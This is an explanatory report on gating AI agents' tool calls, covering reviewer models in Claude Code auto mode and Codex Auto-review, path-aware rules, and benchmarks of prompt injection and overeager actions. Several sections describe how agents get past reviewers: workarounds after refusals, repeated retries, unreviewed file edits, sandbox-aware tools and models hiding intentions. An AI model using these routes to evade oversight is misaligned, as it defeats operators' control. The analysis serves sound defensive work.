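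The subscription renewal by OpenAI's invoice agent shows the same problem with money. Limits on vendors and amounts would not have stopped it, so the gate must distinguish paying an existing debt from taking on a new one. Allowing payments only against an existing purchase order would do this, but it would also block renewals the company wants. That seems acceptable, since a contract is hard to get out of and a person can approve a renewal in a minute.

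These cases suggest that a gate should check the action's target, its destination and the user's request, as well as the tool's name. Ordinary code can check a destination or a purchase order, but a reviewer model or a person usually has to judge whether a vague request covers a particular deletion.

### Harmless steps that combine into harm

Even a careful gate can miss harm that isn't visible in any single step. Suppose a customer asks the agent in a ticket to compare their order with another customer's, and gives the other order's number. The agent reads that order and includes its address in the reply. None of the shop's four gates stops this, because the shop gated neither reading orders nor sending replies.

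OpenAI recommends reviewing an agent's capabilities in combination as well as singly. For example, it warns that an agent with access to sensitive data could disclose it if the agent can also send messages outside. The shop's eight tools form only 28 pairs, which one person could review in an afternoon. Besides the risk of combining reading with replying, that person should notice that an agent could redirect a parcel and then refund it, giving a fraudster both the goods and the money. This review can't cover everything, because longer sequences soon become too numerous to list, and the six agencies warn that agents may chain tools in ways nobody anticipated.

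Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy propose rules that take the whole path into account, meaning every step the agent has taken so far. In Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, each rule is a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, P is the path so far, s* is the step the agent proposes and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is meant to be the probability that s* breaks the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, so it can forbid all emails but can't forbid one because of what the agent read beforehand.

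The shared record matters when several agents work together. A bank might have to keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about pending deals. If the advisers' agent reads about a deal and then passes a task to the traders' agent, the two agents may break this rule even though each stays within its own permissions.

Checking the path needn't be slow. The software can keep a few running facts, such as the most sensitive data read so far and whether anyone has given approval, and update them after each step. It then combines the results of all the rules into one score:

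v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten rules each return 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so an action can be blocked even when every rule gives it a low score. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula gives the true probability of a violation only if the rules fail independently, which is clearly not the case when they react to the same email.

Their rule against data leaks would also work badly in the shop. When an agent sends something outside, the rule scores the action by dividing the sensitivity of the most sensitive data read so far by the highest possible sensitivity. If orders rate 2 on a scale up to 4, every reply after an order lookup scores 0.5. Since the agent looks up an order on most tickets, an ordinary reply would get the same score as a leak. A better rule for the shop would hold a reply only if the agent has read an order from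 someone other than the ticket's customer. That would catch the comparison trick and let normal replies through.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and two of them are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company whose product they describe. They note that the product's scores indicate severity and that nobody has yet checked them against real violation rates.

The available test results are for a similar system, described in *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). Its guard checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a ledger of earlier calls, recording each action, the authority behind it, the estimated risk, the guard's decision and the observed effect. The guard becomes stricter when it detects a risky sequence, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network, or adding a hidden recipient and then sending an email. It also applies a rule to single steps that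 documents and tool results may inform the agent, but only the user or a trusted policy can authorise an action.

Qin and colleagues tested the guard with four models on two benchmarks. On AgentTrap, which has 91 attacks hidden in add-on skills and helper files, between 13% and 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model. With AIRGuard, between 3% and 10% did. The share of harmless tasks that the agents completed fell by at most four percentage points. The cost was higher on DTAP-150, which has 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks in coding, file management, finance, law and telecoms:

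| Model running the agent | Successful attacks without guard | Successful attacks with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed without guard | Harmless tasks completed with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% | 3% | 90% | 78% |

With Sonnet, the guard prevented six successful attacks per hundred malicious tasks, and agents completed 18 fewer harmless tasks per hundred. That would be a poor trade-off for a shop that rarely faces an attack, but it might suit a bank. Two rival defences did worse on harmless tasks, with agents completing only 42% to 60% of them.

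Qin and colleagues also tried putting AIRGuard's policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it. The agent completed as many harmless tasks as before, but the attack success rate on DTAP-150 fell only from 22% to 17%, whereas the full guard reduced it to 4%. A written rule alone was also not enough in the refund experiment on Agent-C.

It isn't clear how much the ledger contributed, because Qin and colleagues didn't test the guard without it. In three of the cases they describe in detail, the guard disrupted the attack by stopping the agent from reading a file or running a script that its task didn't cover. A check on single steps could have done the same. Of the 17 attacks that succeeded against the two GPT models on AgentTrap, 11 did so because the guard didn't recognise the decisive action as dangerous.

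Both approaches also work only if every step is visible. If an agent writes a script that reads a password and sends it away, the guard may detect only one action, running the script. Auto mode's reviewer tries to address this by judging the script's contents. The shop's agent can't run scripts, so its ledger would show every order it reads and every reply it sends. A rule about whose orders the agent has read is therefore easy to add, and probably worth having from the start.

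## How doubtful actions are decided without halting the work

Now that the shop has chosen which actions to gate, it has to decide what a gate does with a doubtful call. Stopping to ask a person every time would bring back approval fatigue.

### Four possible answers

Suppose the broken headphones cost $80 and the agent requests a refund of $120. A gate can answer in four ways:

| Answer | What happens next | Cost if the action was harmless |
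|---|---|---|
| Run it | The tool call takes effect | None |
| Ask a person | The task waits until someone decides | A delay and some of that person's attention |
| Refuse it | The agent learns only that the call failed | The task may fail |
| Refuse it with a reason | The agent learns what was wrong and can try something else | Usually one extra attempt |

When an agent tries to refund more than the customer paid, a refusal with a reason works best. If the gate returns "the customer paid $80 for this item", the agent can correct the amount without help from staff. If the gate gives no reason, the agent might repeat the same request or give up on a customer who is owed money.

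False blocks are also more tolerable when the reviewer tells the agent why it blocked an action. In Anthropic's first published tests of auto mode, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If every false block ended the session and the errors were independent, a session with 250 harmless calls would have a 63% chance of being ended by mistake. An agent that is given a reason usually finds another way to do the task, so the mistake leads to just one retry.

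Similarly, in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, seven were blocked. Four of those blocks led the agent to a safer alternative, and three led it to stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent recovers by itself after more than half of refusals. These figures show that work often continues after a refusal, but not how many of the refusals were justified.

The agent may treat the reason for a refusal as a hint for getting around the block. For example, an agent that can't upload a file might try to email it instead. Both companies therefore send an instruction with the refusal. Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to continue only if it finds a materially safer alternative, or otherwise ask the user. The agent may ignore this instruction, so both products also limit how many refusals it can receive.

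### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code manual, sets out the order in which auto mode checks an action. The first step that applies settles it:

1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user or organisation has written. These can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all Python commands.
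2. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without review. There are exceptions for certain protected files and for the first time the agent reads something outside the project.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer model, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason. In most sessions this is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

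The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without explaining itself. It is instructed to lean towards blocking, because a dangerous action it misses will run without reaching the second stage. The second, slower stage gets the same material for each flagged action, but reasons about it before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and the slower stage cleared nearly all of them. Using two stages saves money because most actions never need the slower one.

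The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's prose, because the agent might persuade it that the user had implicitly approved an action. Claude Code also removes tool results, since a web page or file could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer also read the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had overreached. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

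Without tool results, the reviewer lacks facts it may need. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Claude Code collects some of the missing facts itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, it checks whether any such changes exist and passes the answer to the reviewer. The shop could likewise give its reviewer the amount paid, taken directly from the payment system.

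The agent still reads the tool results, so injected text can influence it. A separate check scans the results first and adds a warning if they seem to contain an attack. To succeed, an attack has to mislead the agent despite that check and produce an action that the reviewer accepts.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Without a limit, an agent could keep trying until the reviewer made a mistake. If the reviewer missed one dangerous attempt in ten and its errors were independent, an agent would get an action through 27% of the time with three attempts and 88% of the time with twenty. Real attempts are often alike, so the reviewer would probably repeat its verdict more often than this calculation assumes, but repeated attempts can still raise the chance of success.

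The limit has less effect in unattended sessions. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end these sessions when they reached the limit. According to the current manual, the agent instead keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false blocks, but gives a persistent agent more attempts. Claude Code can report each refusal to a user's script, so a team that runs agents overnight could add its own limit.

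### When one agent hands work to another

An agent can pass part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works on that part separately. The subagent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user message, so to a reviewer that relies on the user's messages, whatever the first agent asked for appears authorised, even if the user never approved it.

Suppose a shop manager asks the agent to find duplicate customer accounts, and the agent tells a subagent to delete them. A reviewer looking only at the subagent would see a request for deletion followed by a deletion. Auto mode therefore checks at three points:

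- Before the subagent starts, the reviewer examines the task it is about to receive. At this point the manager's original request is still available, so the reviewer can see that she never asked for any deletions.
- While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same steps as the main agent's actions.
- When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its work and its report, because text that it read along the way may have misled it.

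If the final check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top. The warning can stop the main agent from acting on a bad report, but the check can't undo anything the subagent has already done, such as deleting an account.

### Blocks that the user can't lift

Most of auto mode's block rules are what Anthropic calls "soft denies", which don't apply if the user clearly asks for the action. A "hard deny" applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can also add hard denies.

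A hard deny removes one source of error, since the reviewer no longer has to judge whether the user consented. But the rule is still written in prose that a model must interpret, and the model may fail to identify a command that sends data out. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for actions that must never run, and Claude Code applies such rules before it consults the reviewer. The shop should use a fixed rule to ban exports of the customer list, because the export is a separate tool that code can block by name.

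### How Codex Auto-review differs

In Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, a reviewer model answers the agent's requests to leave its sandbox. According to the Codex documentation page *Auto-review*, these include requests to reach a blocked website or edit a file outside the permitted folders. The reviewer also answers requests to use tools that connect Codex to other services, when those tools need approval.

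Trębacz and colleagues use a separate reviewer because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one proposed action should run.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that go to review | Most actions other than reads and edits inside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox and some tool calls that need approval |
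| Agent's visible messages | Hidden from the reviewer | Included |
| Tool results | Mostly hidden from the reviewer | Relevant ones included |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user, if one is present | Stops the turn |

A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message from the user.

The sandbox spares Codex users a great many reviews, but it also limits what the reviewer can catch. If the agent deletes an old file in a folder it may write to, the deletion needs no approval, so the reviewer never sees it. In auto mode, a shell command that deletes the same file would normally go to the reviewer, whose default rules forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

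Codex's reviewer has more evidence about each request because it can read tool results and look things up itself. For example, it could see that a job number came from a list of the user's own jobs. This access also exposes it to misleading text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't approved. Anthropic's finding that extra text made its reviewer worse may not carry over to Codex, which uses a different model and different instructions.

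When the reviewer in Codex refuses an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer with a note that the user has approved it, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

### Does the user's request cover this action?

Both reviewers have to decide whether something the user said covers a particular action. A request covers an action if it authorises that effect on that target. An action that merely serves the user's general goal may not be covered. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions its reviewer had allowed, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

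The Claude Code manual requires permissions to be specific. Telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't let it overwrite the shared copy of some code unless the user also names the branch. An approval covers a single action unless the user makes it a standing one. Prohibitions are easier to give. If the user says "don't push", the reviewer should block every push until the user withdraws the instruction, and the agent can't decide for itself that the instruction no longer applies. This makes sense because reading a permission too broadly can lead to lost data, whereas the same mistake with a prohibition usually just delays work.

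However, the reviewer has to find the prohibition in the conversation. When a conversation gets long, Claude Code may shorten it and drop the message that contained the prohibition. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any boundary that has to hold.

Suppose a developer tells the agent to "clean up the PR". A pull request (PR) is a set of code changes that a developer proposes to merge into a project. The agent rewrites the branch's history to make it tidier, then tries to force-push the result. If a colleague has added work to the branch in the meantime, the push could erase that work.

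If no written rule covers the push, auto mode sends it to the reviewer. The fast filter should flag it. The slower stage then finds force-pushing on the list of blocked actions and looks for an exception. The exception for ordinary pushes to the branch doesn't cover force-pushes. Finally, the reviewer checks whether the developer asked to overwrite the shared copy. The developer didn't, so the reviewer should block the push. The agent can then put its improvements in a new change and push that normally, or ask the developer. If the developer replies "force-push the login-fix branch", the reviewer can allow it.

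In Codex, the agent can edit the project's files without review, but pushing needs network access, which the default sandbox blocks, so the agent has to request approval. The reviewer then rates the action's risk and the user's authorisation separately. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists risk ratings from low to critical and authorisation ratings from unknown to high. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones with enough authorisation from the user. A force-push after a vague request to tidy up should rate as high risk and low authorisation, so the reviewer should refuse it. If the user had specifically asked for the force-push, the risk would be the same but the authorisation would be higher, and the reviewer could approve it.

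If an earlier tool result showed a colleague's work on the branch, Codex's reviewer could take that into account. It might also read a message in which the agent claims that the developer wants the history rewritten. Auto mode's reviewer would normally see neither the tool result nor the message.

Either reviewer could still get this wrong. Anthropic gives the example of its reviewer mistaking "clean up the PR" for consent to a force-push. The company tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

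A developer can usually authorise changes to her own project, but the person writing to the shop's agent is a customer, and a customer who writes "I approve a $500 refund" has no authority over the shop's money. Once the shop has confirmed who is writing, its reviewer should accept a customer's consent for things like closing that customer's own account. For anything the shop pays for, the reviewer should rely on the shop's rules.

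### Adjusting how often the gate asks

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small reviewer model to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse". The training data came mostly from agents working in test copies of real office software, such as a ticketing system and a password manager, and from existing safety benchmarks. Two AI models labelled each action using a list of fourteen patterns, and the researchers settled their disagreements.

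The model should ask a question before acting when, for example, a payment has no amount, a request comes second-hand or a file name matches two files. It should refuse other actions even if the user wants them, such as destroying audit evidence or resetting a password for an outsider.

For each action, the model produces a probability for each answer. If refuse is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise, it ignores the probability of refusal and calculates:

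q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The action runs if q is at least as high as a threshold, and otherwise the model asks a person. Suppose the model gives execute 60%, ask 30% and refuse 10%. Then q is 0.67, so the action runs if the threshold is 0.5, but the model asks first if it is 0.68. An organisation can make the same model more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the threshold that produced the fewest combined errors was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for the ticketing system.

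Moving the threshold never changes which actions the model refuses. Chen and colleagues present this as a safety feature, but actions the model nearly refused can still run. If the model assigns 46% to execute, 45% to refuse and 9% to ask, then q is 0.84, and the action runs even at the password manager's strict threshold. A rule that sends such close calls to a person would be simple to add.

On the main test set of 1,436 actions, with a threshold of 0.68, Safety Sentry asked about 5% of the actions it should have run and ran 5% of those it should have asked about. It refused 93% of those it should have refused. Claude Opus 4.7, working from instructions alone, asked about 14% of the actions it should have run and ran 15% of those it should have asked about. Safety Sentry had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test. On an email system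 it hadn't trained on, it asked about 16% of the actions it should have run.

The shop's staff would get about 20 needless questions per 100 tickets like the one about the headphones at the 5% rate, or about 66 at the 16% rate, instead of 400 approval requests. The shop could reduce both figures by letting order lookups and help-page searches skip review.

Safety Sentry can also consider a user's standing preferences, such as a note that routine changes need no confirmation. These notes help it judge whether the user has consented to an action, but in a test on 100 actions, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the notes were contradictory or outdated.

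### Checking for missing details before a binding step

Sometimes an action is doubtful simply because the agent lacks a piece of information. For these cases, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose checkpoints that pause the agent and tell it what is missing. Their main example is an HR agent asked to "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" when the company employs two Sarahs and the user hasn't given a reason for the bonus.

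The first checkpoint compares the tool call with a list of required fields. It blocks the payment and reports that the employee number and the reason are missing, so the agent can ask for them. Once the agent has both, another checkpoint uses a separate AI model to look for explicit approval in the conversation, and blocks the payment if it finds none. After the payment, a last checkpoint checks the company's ledger up to five times for a new entry. If none appears, the agent gets a warning and shouldn't report success.

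Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested these checkpoints in 144 simulated HR and server-management scenarios. In 120 of them, the agent lacked information, confirmation or authority, and in the other 24 the user had clearly approved the action. They compared the checkpoints with a written policy in the prompt. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Model | Hazardous cases stopped with written policy | Approved actions completed with written policy | Hazardous cases stopped with checkpoints | Approved actions completed with checkpoints |
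|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 90% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 83% | 88% | 75% |

With only the written policy, GPT-4o completed just one of the 24 approved actions. It kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoints seem to solve this, but the checkpoint prompt also told the agent not to ask again once the user had confirmed. The written policy lacked that instruction, which may account for much of the improvement.

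The approval checkpoint also shows a drawback of hiding the agent's prose from the reviewer. In one of the approved scenarios, the agent offers to pay a $1,000 bonus to Sarah Smith and the user replies, "Yes, confirmed. Submit the bonus." Without the offer, the reviewer can't determine the amount or which Sarah the user meant. Showing the reviewer everything the agent wrote would let the agent try to influence the decision. It would be safer for the harness to display the exact payment with an approval button and record the user's approval of that payment.

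Ordinary code can easily check that required fields are filled, but it can't detect whether the agent guessed a value. If the agent had picked one of the two Sarahs and made up a reason for the bonus, every field would have been filled. The agent that chose a computing job with a similar name made the same kind of mistake. The shop's refund gate should therefore check for more than an order number. If the customer has two recent orders that fit the complaint, the gate should refuse the refund and tell the agent to ask which order the customer means.

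## How many dangerous actions reviewer models catch

Whether a reviewer model can replace a human approver depends on how many dangerous actions it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic and OpenAI have measured both error rates on their own products. Two groups of university researchers then tested auto mode on harder cases and found it let most dangerous actions through.

### Anthropic's results from March 2026

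Anthropic first tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real sessions. The second had 52 overeager actions, also from real sessions, that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged. The third had 1,000 synthetic data leaks, such as pushing code to an untrusted server or putting a password in a web address.

| What Anthropic measured | Actions in the set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
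|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks. Without it, a session of 250 harmless calls would have about 21 false blocks instead of one, enough for Claude Code to go back to asking the user.

The second stage also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had rightly flagged, so more are missed. Missed data leaks rise from 18 to 57 in 1,000, and the miss rate for overeager actions more than doubles.

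The 17% comes from about nine of 52 actions, which is too few for a precise estimate. If the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. For the data leaks, the interval would be 4% to 7%.

The 52 actions also aren't a random sample, because they include only those that somebody noticed. The others may be harder for a reviewer to catch. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter, so the 6.6% probably makes the filter look slightly better than it is.

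### OpenAI's results from April 2026

Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's Auto-review with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of sandbox-exit requests that OpenAI's own users had approved.

OpenAI's real sessions contain few dangerous actions, so the safety tests used synthetic ones. Recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refused, was 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for actions that followed injected instructions. The 99.3% figure covers only attacks that ran remote code, stole secrets or uploaded files. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They may be right, but OpenAI's own staff decided which of its reviewer's misses mattered.

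In another test, the reviewer scored 96.1%. A run counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it. This standard is lenient because an agent can do damage before it reaches the refused action.

OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but the two rates can't be compared directly because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Nobody has run both reviewers on the same set, and OpenAI doesn't give the size of its sets. Even if the cases were equally hard, 9.7% lies within the range of uncertainty around Anthropic's figure.

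The refusal rates for harmless actions aren't comparable either. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox and 0.07% of all actions, because most actions never reached it. Anthropic's 0.4% lies between the two, so which company looks better depends on which OpenAI figure is used. Some of OpenAI's refusals may also have been correct, since users approve some actions they shouldn't.

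Anthropic's figure could also depend on the choice of denominator. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) collected 4,000 harmless tool calls from real Claude Code sessions, reconstructed auto mode's routing, and found that only 2,110 of the calls would reach the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include those that skip review. If they do, and the mix is similar, the reviewer wrongly blocks about 0.8% of the harmless actions it sees.

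### Later tests by Anthropic and its partners

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode, mainly by giving the reviewer more facts, such as whether a code repository is public.

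Apollo tested the new version of auto mode on further attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared. Anthropic doesn't report whether false blocks increased, so part of the gain may have come from the reviewer blocking more actions overall. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the reviewer.

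Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions favoured auto mode over manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic checked. It measures harm that actually happened, which depends on what the agent attempted as well as on what the reviewer caught. A session may have had no serious harm because the agent never tried anything dangerous, so the comparison doesn't provide a miss rate for the reviewer.

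The announcement also cites Gusto, a customer where auto mode blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False blocks alone could produce that figure. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and the errors are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would contain at least one false block.

#### The Trajectory Labs comparison

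Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex on prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Model and product | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
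|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The result is weak evidence for auto mode because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, leaving the reviewer almost nothing to catch. If each model faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% amounts to two successes in 2,160. The Codex results are more informative, since successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720. But the reviewer may not have caused the whole drop, because the mode without a reviewer also removes the sandbox.

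Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested. This might have made the attacks more effective against other Claude models, but Anthropic may also have fixed some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its successors. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both products, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran one or more steps below theirs. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which could change the results.

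Attacks may still succeed, even though none did in 720 attempts. The test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and runs of the same scenario are much alike, so it is closer to 72 separate attacks than to 720. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an outside researcher's attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs.

Few agents resist attacks this well without any checks. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) tested six coding products with a different model, GLM-5.2. When the products skipped confirmations, the share of successful attacks rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. The attacks were also different, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, but a team that runs a weaker model will depend much more on its gates.

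### Independent tests of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 requests that are easy to interpret too broadly and tested auto mode on them. The requests were to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. In each case, some targets were authorised and similar ones were off limits. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but a job with almost the same name has to keep running.

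The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Sent to the reviewer | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Auto mode missed every unsafe file edit because it doesn't review edits inside the project. These edits were dangerous because the test environment kept its lists of jobs and of stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list directly. Most companies keep such lists on a server, so the 81% probably overstates the problem for them. But a team that controls its servers through files in the project would have the same problem.

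The reviewer's 70.3% miss rate is harder to discount. The reviewer doesn't see tool results, so it often can't tell whose job the agent is about to cancel. It seemed to react more to how broad or risky a command looked. In production settings, auto mode missed 74.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 88.1% elsewhere, but it blocked 34.8% of safe ones, compared with 9.2% elsewhere.

The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The difference is four tasks out of 128, which could easily be due to chance.

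Ji and colleagues ran each request only once and used another AI model to judge whether each action was safe. A person checked 50 of those judgements and agreed with 44. The researchers caution that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases at the edge of what the user had authorised. Both results also suggest that reviewer models have trouble judging what the user has authorised. Anthropic found that most of its reviewer's misses came from misreading the user's consent.

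#### Harm hidden inside a command

A reviewer can also miss harm that doesn't appear in the command. For example, a developer might ask the agent to run "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. But a file in the project defines what the command deletes, which could include the source code.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues at Singapore Management University (2026) tested auto mode on such commands. They used 682 development tasks in which the obvious approach can cause harm, such as leaking a password, and built another 102 in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each of the 102 is paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command, so a reviewer that sees only the text can't tell the two apart.

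Caper's developers compared it with auto mode. Caper saves a snapshot, runs the command in a sandbox without network access and gives a reviewer model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

| Setup | Development tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
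|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

These aren't miss rates, because an agent sometimes avoids the harm by itself. The setup also differed from the product that Anthropic sells, since the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and auto mode's reviewer ran on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The runs without a reviewer used a different harness, which may explain part of their difference from auto mode. Auto mode and Caper are easier to compare, because both were tested with the same product, agent and reviewer model. However, Caper's inventors ran the test, and their tasks contain the kind of harm it was built to detect.

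Still, Wu and colleagues' other results support their explanation that the reviewer lacked information. In their own harness, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. A stricter reviewer would therefore have been a poor solution. Auto mode's reviewer can judge a script the agent has just written, because the text is in the tool call, but it can't read the code of a tool that was already in the project.

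A malicious tool could detect Caper's sandbox, behave well there and misbehave later, and Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who try this. Restoring a snapshot also can't recall an email or a payment, so the shop couldn't try out a refund this way. The shop has less need to, because little of what its refund tool does is hidden.

Neither group tested Auto-review, Codex's reviewer, so the only outside comparison that includes it is the one its competitor paid for. Most of the harm in Wu and colleagues' tasks happens inside the workspace, where Codex's default settings don't trigger a review.

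A shop that builds its own reviewer can test it in a similar way. The benchmark in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) keeps the requested operation fixed and changes only the evidence that somebody authorised it. The shop could write four versions of a ticket requesting the same $150 refund. In two of them, a manager has approved the refund, and one of these also contains an irrelevant note. In the third, the manager has withdrawn the approval, and in the fourth, the manager approved a refund for a different order. A reviewer that always allows the refund, or always blocks it, would get half of these wrong.

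### Whether newer versions have changed the figures

The published figures are for versions that both companies have since replaced. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 in July 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the program had reached version 2.1.322 by 12 November, and interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

Auto mode now misses fewer of Apollo's attacks, which suggests that it has improved since March. But Anthropic's August announcement includes no new results from the March tests to update the 17% and 0.4% figures. The gap that Ji and colleagues found in April probably remains for most files, because the agent can still edit files inside the project without review, according to the current manual.

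### What the developers don't promise

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It has since made auto mode the default, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Trębacz and colleagues don't expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. They warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including checks on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also treats such checks as a complement to auto mode. The reasoning might reveal a harmful plan even when each action looks harmless enough to get past the reviewer.

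## When an interruption is worth its cost

To decide whether a gate is worth having, the shop has to compare the losses the gate prevents with the attention it takes and the delay it causes. Knowing what share of dangerous actions the gate catches is not enough.

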